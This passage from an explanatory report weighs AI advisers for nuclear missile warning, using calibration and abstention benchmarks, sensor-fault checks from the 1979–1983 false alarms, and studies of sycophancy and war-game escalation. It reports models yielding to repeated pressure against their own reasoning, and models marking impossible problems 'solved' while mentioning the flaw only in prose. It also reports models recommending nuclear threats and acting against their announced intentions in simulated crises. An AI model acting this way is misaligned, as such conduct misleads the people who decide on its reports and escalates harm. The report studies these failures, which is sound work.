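Adviser A has no binned error, because two alarms in ten were attacks, but it is useless because it can't tell an attack from a false alarm. Adviser B is slightly too cautious but far more helpful. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) warns about this weakness of binned error. *CALIBER* (2026) therefore separately measures whether a model's correct answers tend to get higher confidence than its wrong ones.

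The Brier score also rewards honesty. A forecaster who believes the chance is 30 per cent can expect a score of 0.21 if they say so, and a much worse 0.57 if they claim 90 per cent.

Both scores can be misleadingly good when real attacks are rare. In the quiet-period example, only 0.4 per cent of alarms were real, so an adviser that always answered "zero" would score 0.004 on each measure while missing every attack.

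### Getting a number out of a model

The easiest way to gauge a language model's confidence is to ask it for a number. A number given before the model has worked through the evidence cannot reflect a problem it finds later.

Another method is to ask the model the same question many times and count the answers. If it calls an alarm false in 14 of 20 answers, its confidence that the alarm is false is 70 per cent. This takes more computing, and, as in June 1980, agreement can come from a shared fault rather than independent confirmation. A model that misreads a display the same way every time will give the same wrong answer all 20 times.

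A model calculates a probability for each possible next word, so engineers can also read off the probabilities it gives to "attack" and "false alarm". *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies often withhold these probabilities from outside users, and cites earlier research which found that training on human feedback distorts them. A military that ran its own copy of a model could presumably see the probabilities, but it would still have to check them against outcomes.

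ConfidenceBench tests the confidence that models state as a number. It has 200 private multiple-choice questions, which ffrench-Constant and colleagues put to 15 models three times each. Some questions need careful arithmetic or spatial reasoning, and others ask for a particular word from a well-known book. A quarter are meant to be unknowable, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. Someone who guessed at random among four options and stated 25 per cent confidence each time would get a Brier score of 0.1875.

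Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, both with 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question was about as well calibrated, scoring 0.105. Five of the 15 models did worse than the honest guesser. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367 although it was newer than most of the others, so a buyer can't assume that a newer model is better calibrated. More thinking time helped only up to a point. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 0.141 on its low reasoning setting, 0.117 on the standard one and 0.121 on the high one. An adviser set to answer as fast as possible might therefore be less well calibrated.

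On the unknowable questions, the models usually defaulted to 25 per cent confidence, and were right more often than that. This error is harmless, and probably means that some of the questions were easier to guess than the researchers intended. But a missile alarm has no obvious default like the 25 per cent for a four-option question. A model that treated "attack or no attack" as a coin toss would put the probability of an attack at 50 per cent, which is more than 100 times too high for the quiet-period alarm.

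### Declining to answer

At minute nine, the right reply to "Is this an attack?" may be that nobody can know yet. Researchers call such a reply abstention. *AbstentionBench* (2025) counts a reply as abstention if the model admits that it doesn't know or points out what is wrong with the question, but not if it answers the question as written without enough caveats. It found that models trained to reason step by step often failed to abstain on questions that had no answer.

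Models may fail to abstain even when they have registered that something is wrong. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally represented whether a problem was solvable, yet did not decline to answer the unsolvable ones. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found a similar gap between confidence and action when researchers raised the penalty for wrong answers on tests ranging from school arithmetic to expert-level science. The models' stated confidence stayed the same, as it should, because a higher penalty doesn't make an answer less likely to be right. But the models also did not become more willing to abstain, as they should have when wrong answers were penalised more heavily.

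The models had a usable probability but did not apply a sensible decision threshold to it. Instead of recommending an action, an adviser could report the probability and let a person or a one-line formula apply the threshold. All three studies tested models that are now fairly old, and some newer models reject impossible questions much more reliably.

### Doubt about the attack and doubt about the adviser

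Nearly all of this research measures a model's confidence that its own answer is correct. A president mostly wants to know how likely an attack is, which is a different quantity. An adviser could be certain that its calculation was correct and still put the chance of an attack at 30 per cent, just as a mathematician can be certain that a fair coin has a 50 per cent chance of landing heads.

*Blind Spots* (2026) measures a model's doubt about its own competence separately from other kinds of doubt. Before each model tried a computing task, the researchers showed it only the instructions and asked it to estimate its chance of success. They averaged five estimates and compared the result with how often the model succeeded over repeated attempts. Trainers could test an alarm adviser the same way in exercises, by asking it beforehand how likely it is to read a particular radar feed correctly.

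Even slight doubt about the adviser's competence can change the decision. In the crisis example, a satellite alarm followed by a radar detection meant a 99.8 per cent chance of attack. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the adviser misread the radar report, in which case the radar evidence is worthless and the chance of attack is still 30 per cent. The overall chance of attack then falls to about 96 per cent. A president who considers a mistaken war 100 times as bad as losing the chance to fire first would need a chance of at least 99 per cent to justify firing, so the doubt about the radar report rules it out.

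An adviser should still report the two kinds of doubt separately, because people can resolve them in different ways. Only more tracking can show whether an unidentified launch is an attack, but a radar officer can check in seconds whether the adviser has read the feed properly.

### Checks on a faulty sensor

Engineers have several checks for bad data, and an adviser could run them itself or have other software run them. The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983 show that no single check would have caught them all.

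| Check | November 1979 | June 1980 | September 1983 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the data with a physical prediction | Probably not; the simulated attack was realistic | Yes | Only if engineers had allowed for mirror-like clouds |
| Take a vote among sensors | Yes | Yes | No; radar could not see that far yet |
| Trace where the data came from | Yes, with good records | Yes | No; the data came from a real satellite |
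| Ask whether a test is under way | Yes | On 6 June only | No |

Checking against physical predictions would have quickly shown that the June 1980 data was false. Real attacks don't jump from 2 missiles to 200 in seconds, and 220 missiles can't land unnoticed. The same approach could have worked in 1983 with better preparation. Forden, Podvig and Postol calculated in *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (2001) that a line from the Soviet satellite through Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana pointed straight at the sun when the siren went off. Software given the satellite's orbit and the date could have predicted this alignment and marked the next few minutes of data as unreliable.

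But someone would first have had to realise that the alignment mattered. The Soviet designers had chosen the satellite's shallow viewing angle to reduce reflected sunlight, and apparently did not foresee that high clouds could act like mirrors near the equinox. American satellites face the same geometry, and Arms Control Wonk (2008) describes the resulting reflections as harder to filter out than ordinary reflected light.

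A physical comparison can also make a harmless object look more threatening. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, found that the Norwegian research rocket of 1995 closely resembled an American Trident missile on Russian radar. A burnt-out stage trailed behind the rocket much as a Trident's discarded first stage would, and the rocket shed its nosecone at a similar height and speed. Russian satellites watching the American missile fields detected no launches, which probably reassured the Russians.

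Voting among sensors would have exposed the false data in both 1979 and 1980, provided that the adviser compared the sensors themselves, not the command posts' screens. According to the Department of Defense memo to Carter, on 6 June 1980 SAC's display showed 2,000 missiles, the Pentagon's showed 6, the backup command centre's showed 2,020 and NORAD's showed none. A majority vote among the four command posts would have wrongly confirmed an attack. People can also add false votes. *3/6 June False Indications*, a Pentagon talking paper, records that the Atlantic Command incorrectly reported signs of submarine missiles during the 3 June alarm.

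After 1983 the Soviet Union apparently assigned a satellite over the Atlantic to watch the same missile fields from a very different angle, so reflected sunlight was unlikely to fool both satellites at once. This addressed the fault behind the 1983 false alarm, but the second satellite still didn't provide independent confirmation, because both satellites detected heat.

Tracing the data means following a number back to the instrument that produced it. After June 1980, NORAD added software to check whether outgoing messages matched the incoming data, and a screen that let its officers see for the first time what they were sending to others. It also stopped testing its lines with messages in the format of an attack warning. Tracing would have worked in 1979 only if NORAD's computers had recorded how the simulation reached the live display, because months of later tests could not reproduce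 the fault. In 1983 it would not have helped, and might have made the alarm more convincing, because the data came from the expected source.

Asking about tests is the easiest check. In 1979 it would have led someone to look at the simulation NORAD was running. On 6 June 1980, NORAD was trying to reproduce the fault of three days earlier, so an adviser that knew the schedule would have had an explanation for the alarm. GAO reports that NORAD later spent $16 million on a separate test centre to keep simulated data away from the live system. When a test is under way, an adviser should still compare the alarm with the exercise script and check the sensors, because a real attack could come during an exercise.

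### Language models given bad readings

Most of these checks are simple enough for ordinary software. A language model would have to notice their results, weigh them against the other evidence and report them clearly.

In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, Yang and Wang (2026) wrote 30 pairs of mechanics problems to test whether models notice impossible problems. One version in each pair could be solved, and the other changed one fact to make the situation physically impossible. They did not warn the models that some problems were impossible, and they required each reply to end with "solved" or "cannot solve".

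One type of problem is similar to having a faulty sensor. A beam lies on a bed that can push it up but can't pull it down. Under its loads, the left end must lift by 3.49 millimetres, but a gauge shows that it has sunk by 2.84. OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra said that the gauge contradicted the physics and declined to solve the problem. Claude Fable 5.1 also identified the contradiction, but then solved the problem without the gauge reading and reported "solved". The older Claude Sonnet 5 took the reading as confirmation of its mistaken view that the beam had stayed down. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, based its answer on the bad reading.

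Three of the 14 models rejected all 30 impossible problems, while Haiku 4.5 rejected two. Models that were better at solving valid problems were not always better at spotting impossible ones. GPT-5.5 solved 16 of 25 separate valid problems and rejected 28 of the 30 impossible ones, while Claude Opus 4.8 solved 19 but rejected only 7.

Three recent Claude models together missed 12 of 90 impossible problems. In 11 of the 12, the model stated the flaw, answered a corrected version of the problem and still reported "solved". In five of those 11 replies, the flaw appeared only in the surrounding prose. Ignoring a broken gauge is often right, but reporting "solved" is dangerous because software that reads only the final status would miss the flaw. A missile warning display that showed the adviser's verdict without its explanation would lose the same information.

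Yang and Wang then gave four models the option to answer "flawed" and asked them to explain the defect. Three of the four rejected significantly more impossible problems, but three also solved fewer valid ones. Similarly, an adviser told to look for broken sensors will find more of them, which helps prevent false alarms, but it may also distrust a working sensor and miss a real attack.

Models also have trouble with raw numbers. Zhang, Qin and Chen (2026), in *Authority Inversion in LLM-Mediated Ubiquitous Systems*, gave four models motion readings from a wearable device and a user's statement that contradicted them, such as a claim to be sitting at a desk when the readings showed walking. The readings were correct, but on these tasks the models followed the user 88.8 to 100 per cent of the time. Larger models did no better than smaller ones, though all four were small by current standards.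 The researchers' fix raised accuracy to between 21.9 and 27.5 per cent, about what random guessing would achieve with four options.

The models gave more weight to sensor data when its format made the meaning obvious, and they largely ignored long rows of figures. An adviser should therefore receive "satellites working, no launches detected" from specialised software rather than a table of infrared intensities to interpret for itself.

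That arrangement creates another possible source of error. *SCORE-LM* (2026) pairs a language model with a specialised detector that uses radar readings to diagnose faults. It separately scores whether the model reports the detector's verdict faithfully and whether the final answer is right. A model that disagrees with the detector can correct a mistake or introduce one. The test's eight recordings of faults are too few to show which happens more often, but a military buying such a system would want both scores.

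### Filtering false missile tracks

Machine learning is already further advanced at the narrower task of filtering out false missile alarms. The Space Force tracks more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with about 1,200 false alarms for every real event, according to *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* (Sodders, 2023). In a trial on more than 100,000 recorded tracks, machine-learning software removed 80 per cent of the false ones without discarding a real event. Northrop Grumman's *Ground Systems* page gives the reduction as 70 per cent.

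The counts are hard to interpret because they imply only five or six real events a month, but Hayes estimated at least six launches in a single quiet shift at the main satellite warning base. The two figures must refer to different things. The claim that no events were lost depends on how many real events the trial contained. If the proportions matched those in service, it contained only about 80, and a perfect result on 80 events cannot rule out a miss rate of 3 or 4 per cent.

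Astronomers use a similar filter for asteroids. *A Two-Stage Deep Learning Detection Classifier for the ATLAS Asteroid Survey* (2021) reports that the filter cut the number of false tracks people had to review by about 90 per cent and lost 0.4 per cent of real objects. It did poorly on types of image missing from its training data. Missile filters have the same limitation. A Northrop manager told C4ISRNET that engineers must add new foreign weapons to the training data as they appear. The manager also said the software would still show doubtful tracks to an operator, which is much safer than deleting them.

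A track filter would not have prevented the false alarms of 1979 or 1980, because the sensors worked correctly and the errors arose later, in computers and communications equipment. It might have helped in 1983, but only if its training data had included sunlight on high clouds.

### No data from real attacks

The main objection is that nobody can train or test an adviser on a real nuclear missile attack. Serious false alarms are also rare, and each tends to have a new cause, so learning from one may not help with the next. Brown warned Carter in 1980 to be ready for "another, unrelated malfunction".

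A fault can escape detection even when it has happened before. After the alarm of 3 June 1980, engineers installed software to detect and stop that error. When a similar error occurred on 6 June, the software did not catch it in time, and SAC's crews started their engines again. NORAD later fixed the known problems, but GAO's 1985 testimony, *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, reports that false events had continued.

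The usual reply is that detecting a fault requires data on how equipment normally behaves, not on attacks. Such data is plentiful, because warning satellites regularly detect test launches and space launches, and radars track known satellites. Engineers can use it to learn what healthy sensors produce and check for departures from it. This reply is convincing for the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, since an adviser needs no experience of nuclear war to notice that a display shows 200 missiles while working satellites and radars show none.

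An adviser is much worse at recognising a faulty sensor if it treats anything unusual as a fault, because a real attack would also be unlike anything in the records. Two hundred simultaneous launches would look abnormal to any system trained on peacetime data. The adviser therefore has to test the equipment and the data path separately from what they report. A radar that still tracks known satellites correctly is probably working, even if its other reports are strange.

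Sensors may also behave differently in a crisis than peacetime data suggest. *Benchmarking Sensor Robustness in Plasma Diagnostic Models* (2026) describes this problem in experimental fusion reactors, where heat and electrical interference tend to disable sensors just as the plasma becomes unstable and operators need them most. Explosions, jamming or sabotage could similarly disable radars in a nuclear attack. Combining many sensors does not fully solve this problem. *Latent Channel Completion for Forecasting in Sensor Networks with Failed Detectors* (2026) cites evidence that combined systems can become unreliable when one sensor fails, even if they outperform any single sensor in normal conditions.

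The 1983 alarm is a harder case for the reply, because the satellite was working. More years of ordinary operation would have helped, and by 2000 Russia had a large record of natural effects like that night's reflections. But the system had only entered service in 1983, so Petrov had no such record.

Engineers also cannot use data from normal operation to calibrate an adviser's estimate of the probability of attack. They can create thousands of realistic faults and measure how often the adviser notices them, but they have no real attacks against which to check its probabilities. An adviser could therefore have a tested record of detecting when a display does not match the sensors, while its estimate of the probability of attack would still depend on an assumed base rate.

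## Whether a model keeps its judgement under deadlines and pressure to confirm

Rank, deadlines, repetition and framing can pressure an adviser to confirm an alarm without adding evidence that it is real. In 2025 and 2026 researchers measured how language models respond to such pressure in medicine, accounting and general knowledge. Simulated nuclear crises from the same period are better known but reveal less about how a model would handle an alarm.

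### Telling pressure from evidence

The adviser should give weight to a superior's insistence only to the extent that the superior may know something the adviser does not. A general who is sure of an attack may have a good reason, since generals get information from aides, phone calls and secret briefings. The adviser can treat the insistence as weak evidence with its own likelihood ratio.

In the earlier crisis example, a lone satellite alarm meant a 30 per cent chance of attack. At minute six a general says, "This is an attack. Confirm it." Suppose generals would insist on confirmation in 90 per cent of real attacks and 60 per cent of false alarms. The general's insistence then has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, which raises the chance of attack to 39 per cent. The adviser should report this small change and ask what evidence the general has: "One satellite system reports launches, and any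 missiles would still be beyond radar range. I can't confirm an attack. What evidence do you have that I don't?"

The general replies, "The same screen as you, and four minutes to brief the president." The general is therefore relying on data the adviser has already counted, so the estimate should return to 30 per cent. The general then repeats the demand three more times. These repetitions have a likelihood ratio of 1, because the general would make them whether or not missiles were coming. The adviser should hold its estimate and say what could change it: "Still 30 per cent. Radar should show any missiles by minute 12."

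At minute 12 a radar officer reports dozens of objects on ballistic paths towards the United States, and the adviser finds the same tracks in its own radar feed. This evidence has a likelihood ratio of 950. The adviser should change its answer at once, without defending the old one, and say, "Radar now independently confirms the launches. I put the chance of an attack above 99 per cent."

| What reaches the adviser | Sound adviser | Yielding adviser | Stubborn adviser |
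|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite alarm in a crisis | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| The general's first demand | 39% | 39% | 30% |
| "The same screen as you" | 30% | 39% | 30% |
| Three more demands | 30% | 68% | 30% |
| Radar reports missiles | 99.8% | Over 99.9% | 30% |

The yielding adviser treats every demand as new evidence, so its estimate more than doubles without any new information. The stubborn adviser's firmness looks admirable until radar confirms the attack, but it then still tells the president that the attack is unconfirmed, which is a miss.

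A general looking at the same screen as the adviser may understand it better, and the adviser can check a reason such as "those launches all came from known submarine patrol areas". If the adviser has no radar feed of its own, it should ask which radar the report came from and say that it is relying on the general's word. People can also be pressed to dismiss an alarm, as when the officer at Pearl Harbor told the radar operators not to worry. In that case too, an adviser should check the reason, that American bombers were expected, rather than defer to the officer's rank.

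### Pressure over many turns

Many tests of sycophancy stop after a few exchanges, but *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) continued for up to 25 turns. A second language model played a persistent user who was sincerely wrong, and tailored each challenge to the previous answer. In one conversation, the user insisted that traffic lights detect cars by weight. DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly explained that the sensors detect metal, but agreed with the user on the twelfth turn. Its written reasoning described agreeing as a lie and included a plan to add a correction, but the reply left the correction out.

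The researchers counted a model as giving way only if it stated the false belief as a general truth. On 100 questions that each contained a false assumption, the results were:

| Model | Gave way by turn 5 | Gave way by turn 25 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% |

These figures include the 2 to 8 per cent of questions on which a model did not give the correct answer even at the start. The turn-5 figures are probably more relevant to a warning conference, which lasts minutes, and they are already bad. A short scripted test would have made the models look better. With fixed challenges, DeepSeek gave way on only 20 per cent of questions by turn 5, compared with 50 per cent when the simulated user adapted.

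When a model gave way and its reasoning was visible, the correct answer usually still appeared in that reasoning, in 50 to 89 per cent of cases depending on the model and the type of question. People could therefore catch some of these failures by reading the reasoning as well as the reply, if the model shows it and they have time.

Emotional appeals weakened the model's position 44 per cent of the time, about twice as often as logical arguments or plain disagreement did. Someone who believes that missiles will land in 20 minutes is likely to make emotional appeals without meaning to.

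Models can keep their judgement under pressure. *SycoEval-EM* (2026) simulated emergency patients who pressed for treatment they didn't need. When a frightened patient demanded a head scan, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused through all ten rounds, while Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite ordered the scan by the third. Across the models in the study, simulated patients who appealed to fear got a head scan about half the time, but opioids for back pain only 22 per cent of the time. Tang and colleagues similarly found that models resisted stereotypes better than false facts. They suggest that safety training teaches models not to endorse stereotypes, but that no equivalent training teaches them to defend facts.

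If that is right, an adviser might refuse to recommend a nuclear launch yet give way when an officer asks it to confirm that an attack is real. The second request sounds like a question of fact, but the answer could persuade the president to fire.

### Who is doing the pressing

In *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?*, Wang (2026) tested some of the newest models in a situation closer to a chain of command. Twelve configurations of models from the GPT-6, Claude 5.5, Gemma and Qwen families each played a senior associate at an audit firm and estimated how much a fictional manufacturer should set aside for losses such as unpaid bills. Each model then received a message saying that someone thought its estimate was too high or too low, and that no further information was available.

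The partner in charge of the audit shifted the average estimate in nine of the 12 configurations, while a colleague of equal rank and a reviewer from another firm each shifted it in seven. The client's finance chief, who had an interest in a lower figure, had much less success. None of the GPT-6 models ever lowered its estimate under that pressure, and neither did Claude Opus 5.5 or Sonnet 5.5. Hinting at a promotion or a job did not make the models yield more, and they often reported the hint as a threat to their independence.

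Wang concludes that the models distrusted people with a stake in the outcome but deferred to people without one, inside or outside the firm. This is worrying for missile warning, because a general on the conference call resembles the partner much more than the finance chief. The general is senior, works for the same side and has no obvious personal interest in a false report.

The size of the effect varied widely between models. Wang measured it as a share of the gap between the company's figure and the auditors' expected figure. Compared with a neutral request to confirm or revise the estimate, the partner's disagreement moved GPT-6 Astra's estimate by 1.4 per cent of that gap, which could easily be chance. It moved Claude Sonnet 5.5's estimate by 24 per cent and that of Gemma 4, with its reasoning switched on, by 67 per cent.

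The GPT-6 models and Opus moved almost entirely towards the more cautious figure. Auditors agree that assuming larger losses is the cautious choice, but missile officers could disagree about which choice is cautious. One officer might confirm a doubtful alarm to avoid missing a real attack, while another might doubt it to avoid an unnecessary war. The audit results don't show which way the same models would lean in a missile alarm.

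Models that revised an estimate usually worked it out again from the case file, and most did not mention the person who had objected. If only the final answer is recorded, the adviser could therefore appear to have reached the general's conclusion independently. Wang recommends keeping the whole exchange and proposes that future tests instruct models to treat a challenge without evidence as a request for evidence.

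Another common response to pressure is to refer the decision to someone more senior. In *GAIN* (2026), a test of workplace dilemmas, GPT-5 did this in 31 per cent of cases without added pressure and in 54 to 72 per cent with it. Referring a decision upward is often sensible in an office, but an adviser on a call with the president has nobody more senior to ask and still has to give an estimate.

Researchers disagree about how much a source's rank matters. *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) found that models were more likely to adopt a doctor's wrong answer if the doctor was senior. *Cross-modal bias in medical vision-language models* describes a test called EchoBench, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet abandoned a correct reading of a medical image in 46 per cent of trials and GPT-4.1 in 59 per cent. This happened most often when the user presented as a senior physician.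 But *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) found that models went along with a stated norm 80 to 88 per cent of the time, whether it came from a few people's casual remarks or an executive order.

These results may be compatible. In half of Wang's configurations, the partner moved the estimate significantly more than the equal-ranking colleague did, and in the rest the difference was not statistically significant. Ordinary disagreement already sways many models, and rank seems to strengthen that effect. An adviser that learned only to resist pressure from generals could still give in when a group of lower-ranking officers disagreed with it.

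Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) tested that sort of group pressure in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*. After a model answered a question, they showed it the answers of six simulated colleagues, without reasons. When the colleagues were split, with three giving the right answer, the model abandoned a correct answer 16 per cent of the time. When all six gave the same wrong answer, this rose to 63 per cent. Unanimity had a smaller effect when the colleagues were right, raising the share of mistakes the model corrected from 33 to 52 per cent. The questions the model had already got wrong were probably harder, which may explain part of the difference.

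All four models in that experiment were small and are now old, so the percentages may not apply to a current adviser. But a current adviser could face this kind of pressure if six officers read the same faulty data, as in June 1980, and all reported an attack.

### Doubt makes yielding more likely

An ambiguous alarm may also make a model easier to sway. In *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured each model's uncertainty before applying any pressure. They asked GPT-5.4 each question 50 times and counted it as certain on that question if it always chose the same answer. They then suggested a new, wrong option and let the model switch.

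On business questions, GPT-5.4 switched its answer 14 per cent of the time when it had been certain and 30 per cent when it had not. On economics questions the figures were 5.5 and 22 per cent, but on medical diagnoses uncertainty made almost no difference. Models also switched more often when the user appeared to be an expert or the suggestion was plausible. These conditions all apply at minute nine of a missile alarm, when the general is an expert, an attack is plausible and the adviser ought to be uncertain.

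Some of this yielding is reasonable, because people who are unsure should listen more to those who may know better. But an adviser can be unsure about an attack and still be certain that the evidence doesn't yet settle the question. It might be easier to defend "radar can't see that far until minute 12" than the number 30, because the first is a fact that stays true even if a general disagrees. No one has tested whether stating the reason this way makes a model less likely to yield.

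### Training that causes stubbornness

Training a model to resist pressure sometimes makes it resist evidence too. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) separately measured how often four small models dropped a correct answer when a user merely disagreed, and how often they corrected a wrong answer when given a relevant reference note.

In one experiment, training Llama 3.1 8B to keep its answers under pressure reduced its rate of yielding on fact-checking questions by 33 percentage points, but also reduced the rate at which evidence corrected its mistakes by 54. An adviser with that fault would behave like the stubborn one in the table. On questions about obscure people and things, however, the same training reduced yielding by 42 points and slightly improved the response to evidence, so resisting pressure and responding to evidence don't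 always conflict. Training for both at once produced fewer conflicts but did not eliminate them.

*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) offers a likely explanation, which is that yielding to a user and learning from new information rely on partly overlapping components inside a model. That seems plausible, because both involve changing an answer after somebody says something. It also means that when a developer reports less sycophancy, a buyer still needs to know whether the model changes its answer when given new information.

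Measuring accuracy alone can hide both stubbornness and a tendency to yield to pressure. *BASIL* (2025) compared models' probabilities with the correct Bayesian answer and found that some models responded too weakly to evidence. Social pressure sometimes pushed these models closer to the right answer by accident. In an exercise where the attack is real, a stubborn adviser could score well because a general bullied it into the correct conclusion.

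### What deadlines do

A deadline can leave a model less time to reason, and talk of urgency can change its behaviour even when the time available stays the same. *Late but Valuable* (2026) demonstrates the first effect. Answers with the most reasoning produced about ten times the gain of answers with no reasoning, but all of them missed a 2.1-second deadline. About 97 per cent of the answers with no reasoning met it.

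A delay of several seconds matters little when the president has six minutes, but it matters more if a buyer sets a tight time limit for the software, such as the Defense Innovation Unit's five seconds. Five seconds could be enough for software that combines sensor tracks, but it might not give a language model time for the reasoning that would expose a shared fault.

*Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026) studied how urgency affects negotiations between models. Some models received a countdown at every turn, while others received only a reminder, with no time given, that the deadline was approaching and that they should "act with urgency". The reminder led to more deals than the countdown. Negotiators have good reason to make a deal before time runs out, but an adviser has no similar reason to reach a verdict. An adviser that responds the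 same way could be influenced more by an officer's urgent tone than by whether radar evidence will arrive before the president must decide.

### Payne's simulated nuclear crises

Researchers had already put language models into simulated wars. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues found that most of the models they tested escalated conflicts between invented countries, in rare cases to the use of nuclear weapons. The same year, Lamparth and colleagues found that models could respond more aggressively than national security experts to a crisis between the United States and China.

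*AI Arms and Influence*, a February 2026 paper by Kenneth Payne of King's College London, tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash as the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the other's move. They then announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which did not have to match that intention. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

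Nine games were open-ended, and 12 had a deadline. In the open-ended games, Claude won all six of its games against other models, and GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games. Under a deadline, Claude won two of six and GPT-5.2 won six of eight. GPT-5.2's typical peak of escalation also rose, from nuclear posturing to strategic nuclear threats. GPT-5.2 had looked passive until it faced a deadline, then became very aggressive, so a developer who tested an adviser only without time pressure could badly misjudge it.

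The cause of the reversal is less certain. Each deadline was tied to a particular scenario, so the paper acknowledges that the games cannot fully separate the effects of the two. A deadline also changed the incentives, because a player losing near the end had little to gain from restraint. GPT-5.2 may have been responding sensibly to the rules of a game that rewarded winning, whereas an adviser in a missile alarm gains nothing by escalating before its deadline.

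The most serious criticism concerns accidents. To imitate technical failures and unauthorised acts, Payne gave each nuclear-level action a 5 to 15 per cent chance of an accident, which moved the action one to three steps up the scale, never down. Accidents happened 46 times and affected 86 per cent of the games.

Three games ended in all-out nuclear war. In two of them, GPT-5.2 had chosen a lesser action, and the accident rule turned it into all-out war. One was a final nuclear warning, and the other was an expanded nuclear campaign, which GPT-5.2 described as strikes on military targets in the disputed area. Both games ended before it could explain or correct what had happened. In the third game, Gemini chose all-out war deliberately.

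The paper discloses this, but some of its footnotes still describe GPT-5.2 as choosing all-out war. It also includes both accidents in its count of how often GPT-5.2 reached that level, and cites GPT-5.2's supposed willingness to go that far as evidence that Claude's restraint was learned. Claude often threatened strategic strikes, only two steps below all-out war, so an unlucky accident could have given it the same record.

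Real failures can also reduce escalation, as when an order doesn't arrive or a missile doesn't launch. A rule that only escalates therefore can't show how often a crisis between such models would end in all-out war. It weakens the other findings less, because an expanded nuclear campaign is still a nuclear attack, and no model ever chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering. *Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026), a summary for general readers, states that all-out strikes happened "a couple of times by accident" and once by choice.

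Peters also quoted 95 per cent as the rate of nuclear use, but in the paper's results it is the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals, such as alerts or threats. The claim has some basis, since Payne writes in the summary that models used battlefield nuclear weapons in almost all the games, but those models were playing leaders and trying to win.

No model in these games had to judge whether an alarm was real. The closest case was an accident, because only the side responsible knew it was unintended. But the opponent still had to judge why a real act had happened, while an adviser in a false alarm has to judge whether anything has happened at all. Newer models have since replaced all three and might behave differently in the same games.

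### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested models on policy advice instead of role-play. Its 151 scenarios cover escalation, arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. In the 76 escalation scenarios, a model advises a nuclear-armed state to take no forceful action, to threaten or use conventional force, or to threaten or use nuclear force. Eight models answered every version of each question five times, giving about 380,000 answers.

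Models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 per cent of their escalation answers. ERNIE did so least often and GLM most often; both are Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers recommended threats. Every model recommended actual nuclear use less than 2 per cent of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. These results are less alarming than Payne's, although frequent advice to make nuclear threats could be dangerous in a real crisis.

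Some scenarios also included two extra sentences, one saying that the state's survival was at risk and the other raising a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. These increased the share of nuclear answers by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM, with no significant change for the other five models. Because the two sentences always appeared together, the results don't show whether the threat or the suggestion caused the increase. The identity of the state had a larger effect. Averaged across the models, the nuclear share was 31 per cent when they advised North Korea and 10 per cent when they advised the United States. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), which compares answers in Japanese and English, reports that language can also affect the answers.

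These framing effects were fairly small compared with the sycophancy results, but the benchmark applied very little pressure. Each model answered once per conversation, and nobody argued with it. It also had to choose from a fixed list of policies that did not include asking for more information, which is often the best response to an unconfirmed alarm. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of the escalation questions, models chose it in 12 of 64 answers. As with Payne's study, newer models have replaced most of those tested.

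The most useful result for an adviser may be how often the models gave different answers to the same question. All five of a model's answers matched on only 43 per cent of escalation questions, ranging from 25 per cent for DeepSeek to 72 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On 24 per cent of the questions, a model gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers. The researchers shuffled the options each time and used a setting that allows answers to vary, so some disagreement was to be expected. Gemini, the most consistent model, also recommended nuclear use most often, so consistency wasn't a sign of restraint.

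An adviser that answers inconsistently gives an impatient officer another way to get a confirmation. Suppose it wrongly confirms a given false alarm in one of every ten fresh conversations. If five officers each ask it separately, and their answers vary independently, there is a 41 per cent chance that at least one of them hears "attack confirmed". If only one does, that officer is the most likely to speak up on the conference call. The others on the call would need to know that the same adviser, using the same data, gave the other four officers a different answer.

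## What people do with an AI adviser's warning or doubt

Even if the adviser gives every officer the same careful answer, the officers still have to decide what to do with it. They may follow a wrong warning because they trust machines too much (*automation bias*), or reject a correct judgment because a machine produced it (*algorithm aversion*). Most experiments on this tested students and members of the public who had nothing at stake.

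### A wrong warning that people believed

The experiment closest to Petrov's position comes from an undergraduate thesis. The student put 113 people through five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea. In each, participants had a minute and 45 seconds to read 25 early-warning indicators, estimate the chance that North Korea would launch, and decide whether to strike first. After each of the first four crises, they learned what North Korea had done.

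Two of the three groups also saw a risk estimate. The student controlled the estimates, but the participants believed they came from a language model trained on military data. In the fifth crisis the indicators gave little cause for alarm, but the estimate put the chance of a North Korean launch at 67 per cent and came with a recommendation to strike.

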